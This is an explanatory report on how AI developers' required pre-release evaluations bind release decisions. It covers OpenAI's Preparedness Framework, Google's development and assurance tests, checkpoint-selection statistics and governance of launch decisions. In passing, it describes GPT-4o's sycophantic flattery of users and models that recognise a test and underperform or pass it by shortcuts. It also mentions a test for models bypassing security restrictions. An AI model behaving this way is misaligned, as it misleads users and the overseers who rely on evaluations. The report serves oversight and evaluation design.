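# Required evaluation steps before an AI model is released: when they bind the decision, and what to do when one is skipped

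## What a required evaluation step is, and what it means for it to bind

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to find faults and to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Many of these tests are optional. A required evaluation step is an evaluation, review or report that a company must complete before a given release, under its own rules or the law. A rule may require only that the company run a test, leaving it free to release the model whatever the result, or it may forbid release until the model passes. Much confusion about release decisions comes from using the word "required" for both.

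Developers publish most of these rules in safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess severe risks and make decisions about development and release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "severe" only for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three fields in which a model might contribute to harm on that scale: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves AI.

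In each field, the framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from such an ability less likely. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate classifier models, watch accounts for misuse, limit access to vetted users, and protect the model's files from theft.

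### From training to public release

Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron under rules much like OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

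During training, Heron runs in an isolated environment with no internet connection. Its developers test saved copies of the half-trained model, mostly to guide their own work. Required steps are rarer at this point. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers a model still in development only if forecasts suggest it might pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It offered this as early guidance and was still working on a framework to codify it.

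The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff start using Heron for real work. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model at this stage at OpenAI can reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model behaves as its developers intend and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for a particular failure, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of earlier coding sessions and measure how the new model tends to act in them. This means a required step can be due months before any customer sees the model.

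Heron's developer might then offer the model to a limited group, such as professionals who defend hospital networks. OpenAI runs two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, and treats limited access as part of external deployment. Vetting users is a safeguard in OpenAI's framework, so a developer may reasonably give a small group abilities it withholds from everyone else.

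Before public release, under rules like OpenAI's, the developer runs automated capability evaluations and, where these leave doubt, slower studies with human experts. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If Heron has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. An internal advisory group reads the reports and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. When it releases the model, the developer publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) that describes the evaluations, the model's limits and its safeguards.

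A model may need new evaluations after its release. If the developer later lets customers retrain Heron on their own data, or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the old reports may no longer describe what is available. OpenAI treats a change of that size as a new deployment, with new evaluations. Whether a step is required therefore depends on how the rules define a covered release, and a company and its critics can disagree about that before anyone has seen any test results.

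### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework, and its version history begins on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed on 18 December with a "beta" Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). Eleven companies besides Anthropic have now adopted such documents, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The documents differ in detail, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists timetables for evaluations and conditions for halting development among the elements that recur across them.

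In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They committed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If no mitigation could keep the risk below those thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

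That last promise is as strong as a release rule can be, but the commitments are voluntary. Each company defines its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its model has crossed them. Signatories may also change their approach if they announce the change and give reasons. The wording of each company's own framework determines what it is bound to do.

### Completing a step and passing it

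The Seoul text contains a promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and a promise to hold back a model whose risks cannot be brought below a threshold. The first is a completion requirement, meaning that the developer must carry out the step before release, whatever it finds. The second is a result requirement, meaning that release may go ahead only if the step gives a stated result. OpenAI's framework has both. Its completion requirement is that every covered model goes through the automated evaluations before deployment. Its result requirement is that a model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment.

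In this design, an alarming score on a capability test triggers a further requirement on safeguards but does not by itself stop a release. This happened with OpenAI's model Astra in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the first model to reach that level. Astra then needed stronger safeguards, but its release was still in prospect.

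A requirement to complete an evaluation is only as useful as its definition of "complete". Without a good definition, a tester could satisfy the requirement by spending an afternoon running a cyber evaluation on a model that refuses half the questions, and learn very little. OpenAI's framework guards against this by specifying that the test should be run at the most capable settings, on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). Even then, OpenAI treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

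Result requirements can also be weak when they state the result vaguely. Whether a model meets a standard like "sufficiently minimize" is a matter of judgement, and at OpenAI the company's leadership makes the final judgement. It is much easier to satisfy such a standard by persuasion than a numerical one like "at most two successful attacks in fifty", which leaves little to dispute once the test is over.

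### Four degrees of force

A test can inform people's decision, determine it, or have a degree of force in between. It is useful to distinguish four degrees.

An advisory step informs the decision. For instance, OpenAI's advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion, which becomes one part of the evidence, but it breaks no rule if it doesn't ask. A completion requirement means the developer must carry out the step. A written-reasons rule lets the developer depart from the result only if it writes down why. Anthropic's policy has loosely resembled a written-reasons rule since February 2026, when the company dropped its implied promise to pause and began issuing Risk Reports that, as Williams and Freund explain, give its reasons for continuing development and deployment. However, under version 3.0 of the policy, these reports are due every three to six months and are not tied to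 each release. The strictest kind is a result requirement, under which the outcome of the step determines whether the release may go ahead.

The example of Heron illustrates these degrees. Its developer has built fifty simulated company networks, each reasonably well defended. Testers posing as criminals use Heron exactly as customers would get it, with its refusals and screening switched on, and try to make it carry out a complete break-in. Heron passes if they succeed on at most two of the fifty networks. In one scenario, they succeed on nine, so Heron fails. In the other, nobody has run the test by the launch date.

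| Force of the step | Heron fails, with nine break-ins | Nobody ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory step | Release is allowed. The nine break-ins are one consideration among others. | Release is allowed, and the developer has broken no rule. |
| Completion requirement | Release is allowed, because the developer ran the test. | Release is not allowed, unless someone with authority has granted a waiver. |
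| Written-reasons rule | Release is allowed once the developer has written down why it is going ahead. | Unclear. There is no result to depart from, so the rule needs a completion requirement beside it. |
| Result requirement | Release is not allowed until Heron passes, after repairs and a new test. | It depends on the wording: no release if the rule demands a pass, but a gap if it only forbids release after a fail. |

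As the right-hand column shows, a badly drafted result requirement can constrain a developer less than a plain completion requirement does. The rules "release only if Heron passes" and "do not release if Heron fails" have the same effect when somebody runs the test. If nobody runs it, only the first blocks the release. OpenAI's rule that High models must have adequate safeguards is conditional like the second, since it applies only to models that reach High and somebody has to find out which those are. The separate obligation to evaluate every covered model closes this gap.

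Another way to close it is to require the developer to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities, but did not claim to have shown that it had them. If a framework calls for stronger safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, a missing test counts against release, because the developer can rule out little about an untested model. A missing test favours release if the framework instead requires proof that the ability exists before calling for stronger safeguards.

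If Heron fails a result requirement that applies only to public release, the developer may still supply the model to its vetted network defenders while it repairs the screening. OpenAI's advisory group can likewise respond to weak safeguards by recommending different conditions of deployment.

### Skipping a step and overriding it

If the model fails Heron's test and the developer releases it anyway, the developer has overridden the result. If the developer releases the model without the test and without a waiver, the test is a skipped step. These are different faults, although critics of a release tend to treat them as one. In an override, the decision-maker sets aside evidence that a skipped test would never have produced.

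Suppose that twenty of a hundred models like Heron have weak safeguards. The test fails eighteen of those twenty and wrongly fails eight of the eighty sound ones. A developer that always obeys the test releases the seventy-four models that pass, two of which are weak. A developer that always skips the test releases all hundred without knowing which twenty are weak. A developer that always runs the test and always overrides it also releases all hundred, but it knows that eighteen of the twenty weak models are among the twenty-six that failed. It can watch those twenty-six more closely or restrict who uses them, and an outsider who sees the results can ask why it released them.

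For a single release, though, overriding a fail is more reckless than skipping the test if the decision-maker has nothing else to go on. An untested model has a one-in-five chance of weak safeguards, while a model that failed has a chance of about 69 per cent (eighteen in twenty-six), and whoever overrides the fail knows this. But eight of the twenty-six fails were false alarms, and an engineer who can show that the test counted harmless network scans as break-ins has a good reason to override. Nobody can defend skipping a test in this way, because there is no result to examine.

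The two faults can also overlap. A manager who expects Heron to fail may find it convenient that the team ran out of time. If the rules require written reasons for an override but don't require the test to be completed, that manager has an incentive to let the test lapse and avoid writing an awkward memorandum.

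## Evaluations that guide development and evaluations that decide a release

Heron's engineers will test the model hundreds of times before launch, mostly to find out what to fix next. Few of those tests can affect the decision to release it. Evaluators of school courses argued about these two uses of evaluation long before anyone applied them to AI, and their terms are still useful.

### Formative and summative evaluation

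In 1963 the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that evaluating a course does more for education while its authors can still change it than after it is finished. The philosopher Michael Scriven replied in 1967 that both uses matter, and named them formative and summative evaluation. Formative evaluation takes place during a programme's development so that its authors can improve it, while summative evaluation takes place at or near the end, for people who must decide what to do with the programme. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) repeats an analogy that Scriven took from the evaluator Robert Stake, in which the cook tasting the soup is formative evaluation and the guests tasting it is summative.

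In the early 1990s Scriven listed ways people had misused his terms. He rejected the idea that formative work can be casual, because developers who rely on a sloppy test are likely to make the wrong changes. He also objected to formative evaluators who suggest improvements without giving an overall verdict. He thought they should provide what he called "early-warning summative", telling the project's staff if the whole programme looks likely to fail while they can still act.

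Scriven also held that formative and summative evaluation differ in purpose and are not separate types. Clinton and Hattie extend this to tests, since people can interpret any test's results formatively or summatively. They describe e-asTTle, a New Zealand system of school tests whose developers resisted pressure from the government and teachers' groups to call it "formative assessment". Teachers had asked for formative tests but at first used e-asTTle more for summative purposes. An AI developer's label for a test may be an equally poor guide to how its staff use the result.

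A gating evaluation is one whose completion or result decides whether a release may go ahead. A summative evaluation doesn't have to be gating, because a developer's final evaluation can be purely advisory.

Clinton and Hattie's separation of a test's purpose from the test itself applies only partly to AI development. Engineers who use a test to improve a model keep changing the model in response to the test's questions, so its final score may reveal little about how it behaves on other questions. A test used both to guide development and to decide a release therefore needs a separate set of questions for each.

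### Google's development and assurance evaluations

Google made this distinction when it built the first Gemini models. It ran development evaluations during training for "hill-climbing", according to the Gemini 1.0 technical report, reprinted by HackerNoon. In hill-climbing, engineers make a change, keep it if the score improves, and repeat. The Gemini team designed these tests itself or took them from academic benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. Developers use such tests to compare a model with its launch criteria and to check whether a fix has worked, according to *Evaluate model and system for safety*, Google's guide for outside developers, last updated in November 2024. In a typical test, the team asks the model hostile questions that all target a single safety policy.

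A group outside the model team ran assurance evaluations at the end of a training run or at another milestone, using prompts that the model team could not see. The group tested the model against the company's safety policies and looked for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological hazards, persuasion and cyberattacks.

The group then passed only high-level insights back to the people training the model. For instance, it might report that Gemini complied too easily when a user presented a dangerous request as fiction, but withhold the forty prompts that had revealed this. The model team would then have to fix the general weakness, because it would not know which answers to correct.

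Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, describe the two functions as improving models and improving decisions. They call the assurance tests "arm's-length" and place them before the decision about public release. They explain that Google designed the tests this way because of data contamination and Goodhart's law. Contamination occurs when test questions get into the training data, so a model may recall answers instead of working them out. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

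A developer that aims for a high refusal rate, for example, could train its model to refuse every question about suicide. Anthropic raised this case in a paper of 13 November 2026, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in the *Business Standard*. Such a model may score well on a refusal test without being any safer, because a person in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help.

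Assurance tests come too late to be enough by themselves. Weidinger and colleagues point to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best after deploying it, when they have lost much of their power to change it. Tests during training give weaker evidence about eventual harm, but engineers can do more about the problems these tests reveal.

Neither Google's guide nor Weidinger and colleagues' definition specifies a score that would prevent a release. An arm's-length test is well suited to be a gate, but it becomes one only if the test must be completed, or must produce a certain result, before the model is released.

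### How much of this the recent Gemini cards document

In April 2025 Google still used both terms. When Fortune (2025) asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out without a model card, a spokesperson said the model had undergone "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published in November, lists development evaluations, human and automated red teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses), and ethics and safety reviews before release. The card notes that this list is incomplete, and it does not use the term "assurance evaluations". Specialists outside the model development team do the human red teaming and give that team high-level findings. Google (2026), in its February responsibility report, describes its testing more loosely as "scaled evaluations and red teaming".

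Later cards keep this arrangement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describe a red team outside model development, which the 3.6 card places in Google's Trust & Safety organisation. A reader looking for the evaluation approach behind Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), published in September, has to follow references back through the cards for 3.7, 3.6 and 3.5 Flash to the Gemini 3 Flash card of December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists the types of evaluation itself, again starting with development evaluations and outside red teaming.

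The recent cards therefore still document testing by people outside the model team, and feedback in general terms. The cards for 3 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash do not mention test questions withheld from the model team. Google may well still withhold them, and red teamers who invent new attacks as they go provide some of the same protection. But an outsider cannot confirm from these cards that Google had to test Gemini 3.8 Flash on a fixed set of unseen questions before release.

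In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The company's partners are MLCommons, AVERI, OpenMined and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Together they are running confidential benchmarks on a version of Gemini Flash Lite. A cryptographically protected environment hides the questions from anyone who might later use them to improve a model's score.

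The 3.8 Flash card also shows that Google gives much less weight to a development result than to a launch threshold. For child safety, expert teams set thresholds that a model must meet before launch, and Gemini 3.8 Flash met them. This is a result requirement, although the card does not give the numbers. In the development evaluations, the model did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash on safety across languages. Google DeepMind called this a slight regression and released the model. Its staff had reviewed the flagged answers and judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because the card contains none of the answers.

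Google DeepMind warns in the same card that the scores cannot be directly compared with those in earlier cards because it keeps refining its automated evaluations. Engineers are right to improve a test that guides development whenever they can, but a test that decides a release would be much harder to trust if its scoring changed with each release and nobody recorded how.

### Why a test that was trained against cannot serve as a gate

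Suppose Heron's developer adds a test for everyday misuse that Heron must pass before release. Testers give Heron 500 dangerous requests, and it passes if it gives at most 5 unsafe answers. If Heron answers 2 per cent of such requests unsafely, it will give 10 unsafe answers on average, twice the limit.

It might still pass by luck. If the questions are a random sample of dangerous requests, the chance of exactly *k* failures is

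C(500, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(500 − *k*),

where C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 500. Adding up the chances for zero to five failures gives about 7 per cent (6.5 before rounding). A sound version of Heron, unsafe on only 0.5 per cent of requests, would pass about 96 per cent of the time. For a single honest attempt, the test separates the two quite well.

But the developer has also saved twenty checkpoints, copies of the model from different points in training. All twenty are equally unsafe, and the team tests each on a fresh sample of 500 questions. The chance that all of them fail is 0.935 to the power of 20, or about 26 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 74 per cent. A checkpoint that passes is no safer than the others, but the team can send it to launch and report its score truthfully.

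| Checkpoints tried | Chance of at least one pass if all are unsafe (2%) | Chance of at least one pass if all are sound (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 96% |
| 2 | 13% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 29% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 49% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 74% | almost 100% |

With one attempt, a safe model is about fifteen times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass is strong evidence of safety. With twenty attempts, it is only about 1.35 times as likely to produce a passing checkpoint, so a decision-maker who hears that Heron passed, but not how many attempts were made, learns almost nothing about its safety.

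Keeping the questions secret does not solve this problem, because the team needs to know only whether each checkpoint passed, and an independent group might still report such high-level results. If all twenty checkpoints are tested on the same 500 questions, their scores will tend to rise and fall together. The chance of a lucky pass will then be lower than 74 per cent, but still usually higher than for a single attempt.

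Training on the test questions makes the test less reliable than choosing among checkpoints does. Suppose Heron fails ten questions and the engineers add those ten, with safe answers, to its training data. If Heron learns those answers and nothing more general, it will make no mistakes on the next run, but users who send it 100,000 dangerous requests of their own will still get about 2,000 unsafe answers. In practice, the training would probably teach Heron something more general and lower its true rate of unsafe answers, but the engineers could not tell from the test by how much.

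Even if developers don't copy a test's questions, the model will gradually come to suit the test if they choose training data and rewards by watching that one score. According to Kumari, Anthropic also warns that predictable questions can let a model pass by a shortcut, without the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

On tests of dangerous knowledge, contamination has the opposite effect. A model trained on the answers to a virology test looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. The developer can still mislead itself by running the test in twenty ways and reporting only the weakest performance. A low score can also be misleading if the model recognises the test and underperforms.

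The simplest way to correct for selection is to let the team choose its preferred checkpoint however it likes, then run the release evaluation on that checkpoint once, with unseen questions. An unsafe checkpoint that got lucky on the development questions then has the same 7 per cent chance of passing as any other unsafe checkpoint. A developer that insists on twenty attempts could instead set a stricter pass threshold, but it would have to allow at most two failures in 500 to keep the chance of a false pass near 5 per cent across all twenty. A safe model would then fail its first attempt nearly half the time.

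### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the 27th, staff could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

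OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the checks before launch. In offline evaluations, staff ran the model on prepared sets of questions to measure its maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced model designers also talked to it at length, which the company called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, mostly concerned with malicious users, could block a launch. Finally, in A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and studied their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

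The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its deployment process, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

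Those favourable numbers are less impressive given how the model was trained. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also counted these ratings, so the company was judging the model partly on the approval it had trained the model to win. Such a test can't easily distinguish a more helpful model from one that has become better at pleasing people.

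OpenAI neither skipped nor overrode a required step here. No rule made the release depend on the testers' impressions, and there was no sycophancy test to run. The company was already working on further evaluations of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it had used these more to track progress than to block a launch.

In the post-mortem, it promised to treat concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each one. It also promised to block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and planned an extra testing phase for interested users to give feedback before some launches.

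These promises are stronger than the old practice, but the one about qualitative signals is hard to enforce. An experienced tester could find something slightly off in almost any model, and OpenAI did not say how much concern, or whose, would stop a release. The account also comes from OpenAI itself and contains no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was at the time. A sycophancy test would probably catch the same fault if it returned, but to catch a fault nobody has identified yet, OpenAI would again depend on testers noticing something odd and managers taking them seriously.

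### How to handle the two kinds of test

Before anyone sees a result, the developer should write down whether the test is formative or gating. Otherwise, staff can present a good result as evidence for release and dismiss a bad one as an experiment. The record should name the model version, the person responsible and the consequence of each possible result. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, sets trigger points in advance for lighter-touch and full evaluations, and a developer could use the same schedule to record whether each test is formative or gating. The developer may later turn a formative test into a gate, but only for future runs and with questions that nobody has used to improve the model.

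Engineers should be free to change, repeat or drop a formative test. They should be able to fix an ambiguous question right away, and they should stop spending time on a test that no longer finds faults. The release does not depend on the score, so requiring permission for every change would slow the work without protecting anyone.

For a gating test, the developer should freeze the questions, scoring, pass line, model settings and permitted number of attempts before the first run, and keep them frozen for one release. Weidinger and colleagues note that sets of hostile prompts need regular review, and that benchmarks become less reliable over time because they may end up in training data. When testers replace the questions, they should draw new ones from the same kinds of request and check that they are about as difficult, so that "at most 5 failures in 500" means the same thing in the next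 release.

Testers will sometimes find a mistake in a frozen test, such as a grading program that counts some polite refusals as unsafe answers. They should correct it for every run and keep the original scores beside the new ones. They should also look for mistakes among the answers marked safe. If they recheck only Heron's failures, every correction will raise its score.

After a genuine failure, the engineers repair the weakness and the testers repeat the release evaluation with new questions. Every retest gives an unrepaired model another chance to pass by luck. The unsafe version of Heron would pass at least once about 13 per cent of the time if allowed two attempts, and 18 per cent if allowed three. Before allowing a retest, the developer should therefore ask what the engineers changed and why they expect it to help.

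Staff should log every run of a gating test, including those that crashed or that somebody stopped early. Without a complete log, a decision-maker would see only the report of the one Heron checkpoint that passed, and not the nineteen that failed. On average, 1.3 of twenty unsafe checkpoints would pass, compared with about nineteen of twenty sound ones, so one pass in twenty is strong evidence that the model is unsafe.

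Formative tests need one firm rule. Anyone who gets an alarming result should have to report it to the people who will decide on the release, even if the developer later drops the test. Where possible, the developer should define "alarming" in advance, for example as a score close to a capability threshold. It should also accept reports from testers who are worried about something they can't measure.

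Google similarly sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which a model can reach before it reaches a critical capability level. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity. It solved eleven of twelve hard challenges in an older set but none of thirteen from start to finish in a newer one, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level. The alert did not stop the release, but the company later did additional cyber testing on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash because earlier models in the series had reached the threshold.

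When a formative evaluation produces an alarming result, the decision-maker should have to respond in writing, by ordering a repair or a follow-up test, or by giving reasons for going ahead without either. The result should not block the release automatically. Engineers may write these tests quickly and run them on half-trained models, and sometimes the test itself is at fault, so an automatic block could let one badly worded question stop a launch.

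Requiring decision-makers to respond to a concern matters as much as requiring testers to report it. The people at OpenAI who decided on the GPT-4o update apparently knew about the testers' unease and weighed it against the quantitative results, so a rule that only required reporting would have changed nothing. A rule that required them to investigate first might have led to a day or two of simulated conversations with angry or troubled users. That might not have exposed the problem, but it would have taken much less effort than a rollback.

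### Whether binding force discourages informative tests

If a bad result can stop a launch, teams have a reason to avoid the most informative tests. Suppose one of Heron's engineers thinks of a test of whether the model helps stalkers find their victims. She expects a one-in-ten chance of an alarming result, which would delay the launch by four weeks, so running the test adds an expected 2.8 days of delay. Her manager may well suggest leaving it until after the launch. If enough managers reason this way, the company could end up knowing less about its models than it would if no test result could stop a launch.

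Educators have had a similar worry. Benjamin Bloom, who applied Scriven's term to classroom tests in 1969, thought formative evaluation was much more effective when teachers separated it from grading. MESHGuides' *From formative evaluation to formative assessment* quotes him on this.

This is a good argument against making every test binding, but a much weaker one against making only a few named gates binding. The team can't avoid a gate, because it can't release Heron until somebody has run it, and if people outside the team write the questions, the team can't make them easy either. The stalking test would be formative. An alarming result would oblige the decision-maker to respond, perhaps with three days of further testing, so the expected delay would fall from 2.8 days to 0.3. If the test saves the engineers half a day of later repairs on average, even a manager who cares only about the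 schedule should want to run it.

A duty to report alarming findings still gives a nervous manager a reason not to test for them, and three days can seem long in the week before a launch. The developer can reduce this problem by also having people outside the model team run formative tests, since a delay affects them less. Scriven's levels of formative evaluation, as Clinton and Hattie list them, range from an author's private improvements to full-scale reviews by external experts. Before each release, decision-makers can also ask which serious risks nobody has tested.

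The objection is hardest to answer when a company chooses its own gates. Managers who know that a difficult test could block a release may leave it off the list, or set the passing score at the level they expect the model to reach. Before May 2025, OpenAI did not treat its hallucination and deception tests as blocking. That is consistent with the objection, but OpenAI may equally have thought the tests too immature to decide a launch. After a public failure, it promised to make the same issues blocking, which suggests that embarrassment can also push a company to add gates.

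A developer can check whether its own rules are having this effect by counting the formative tests its teams run, and the alarming results they report, before and after a new gate comes into force. If both counts drop sharply while the models grow more capable, the teams have probably stopped looking for problems.

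## Who decides on a release, and how evaluation results reach them

The people who test a model rarely decide whether to release it. They report their results to someone more senior, who has usually not watched the tests and has other things to consider, including the launch date. Even a well-run test can fail to protect anyone if its warning doesn't reach that person, or if they are free to ignore it.

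### From test results to a recommendation at OpenAI

If Heron's developer follows OpenAI's April 2025 framework exactly, someone must first establish whether the framework covers Heron. It clearly covers a new frontier model meant for customers, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's capabilities have grown significantly and unexpectedly. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reads the evaluation reports, makes the final decision, though OpenAI gives it that authority on very few other questions.

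Each automated evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. If Heron stays below all of these scores, the group may conclude that Heron has not reached that level and recommend no further action. If Heron exceeds one, the group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the test was. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory.

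The developer may therefore stop investigating after a low score on the automated test, but a high score leads to further study. If the test is too easy, the developer spends a few weeks on unnecessary study. If it is too hard, or Heron deliberately underperforms, a dangerous model may pass without further study.

For a model that has reached High, staff identify the plausible routes to severe harm and choose safeguards for each, along with a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" it must reach. OpenAI may therefore have a precise pass mark internally, such as a rule that Heron's screening must stop 99 per cent of requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, but the published framework contains no such figures. It gives examples of useful evidence, such as how much effort a red team needs to defeat the refusals and how quickly staff can fix a known weakness. OpenAI warns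 readers not to treat these examples as a checklist.

After reading the Safeguards Report, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

Results tend to lose detail as they move up this chain. Heron's testers may know that seven of their nine break-ins used the same trick, which any competent criminal would find within a day. Their report might give only the total, nine networks out of fifty. The summary for the chief executive might then state that the safeguards stopped 82 per cent of attacks. That figure is accurate, but the chief executive would not know from it how easily a criminal could get in.

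If a serious warning has a 90 per cent chance of being passed on at each of three handovers (from tester to report, from report to recommendation, and from recommendation to decision), it has only a 73 per cent chance of reaching the people who decide. A separate route that works half the time would raise this to about 86 per cent. OpenAI has a partial version of such a route. It documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who finds her warning missing from the summary can raise it while there is still time.

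### Who has the last word at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership may decide without the advisory group's participation, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster" the decision.

Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a divided group may make a recommendation that most of its members oppose.

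The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the company's leadership and can review its decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

| Point in OpenAI's chain | Who acts | Degree of force | Does this person answer for the launch date? |
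|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations and Capabilities Report | Evaluation staff | Completion requirement | The framework does not specify. |
| Recommendation on release | Safety Advisory Group | Advisory | Not formally, but leadership appoints the members. |
| Adequate safeguards for a High model | Leadership, on the group's advice | Result requirement, with a standard that depends on judgement | Yes, if the chief executive decides. |
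| Decision to release | Chief executive or designee | Final unless the board intervenes | The chief executive does. A designee may or may not. |
| Review of the decision | Board and its safety committee | Optional to begin, binding if the board reverses the decision | Not for the day-to-day schedule. |

The choice of designee could matter a great deal, because the framework would let Heron's chief executive delegate the release decision to the head of safety or to the head of a product team that has already booked the launch event.

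OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployment decisions, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will publish its findings with each frontier release. This resembles a written-reasons rule, but leadership doesn't have to disclose publicly that it rejected the group's advice or explain why. Heron's chief executive could overrule the group and then publish an accurate account of the launch's benefits.

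### Why the launch date matters

A chief executive is responsible for the launch date along with everything else the company does. Suppose that delaying Heron for a month of repairs would cost its developer $40 million, and that the repairs would prevent a failure that would do $2 billion of damage, mostly to other people. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the delay would be worth its cost whenever the chance of that failure was above 2 per cent. If it expected to pay for only a quarter, the threshold would be 8 per cent. If the chance was between 2 and 8 per cent, a chief executive who looked only at the company's accounts would release a model that the public had good reason to want held back.

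An adviser who will be blamed for an accident but not for a delay has the opposite bias. She might hold Heron back over a risk of half a per cent, even though another month without it would leave hospital networks less well defended. So it makes sense for one group to assess the risk and for someone with wider responsibilities to make the decision, as OpenAI does. But this works only if the advisers can deliver bad news without worrying about reappointment, and at OpenAI their reappointment depends on the person they advise.

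California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's published procedure doesn't show whether he is right, because it would read the same whether the chief executive was cautious or reckless.

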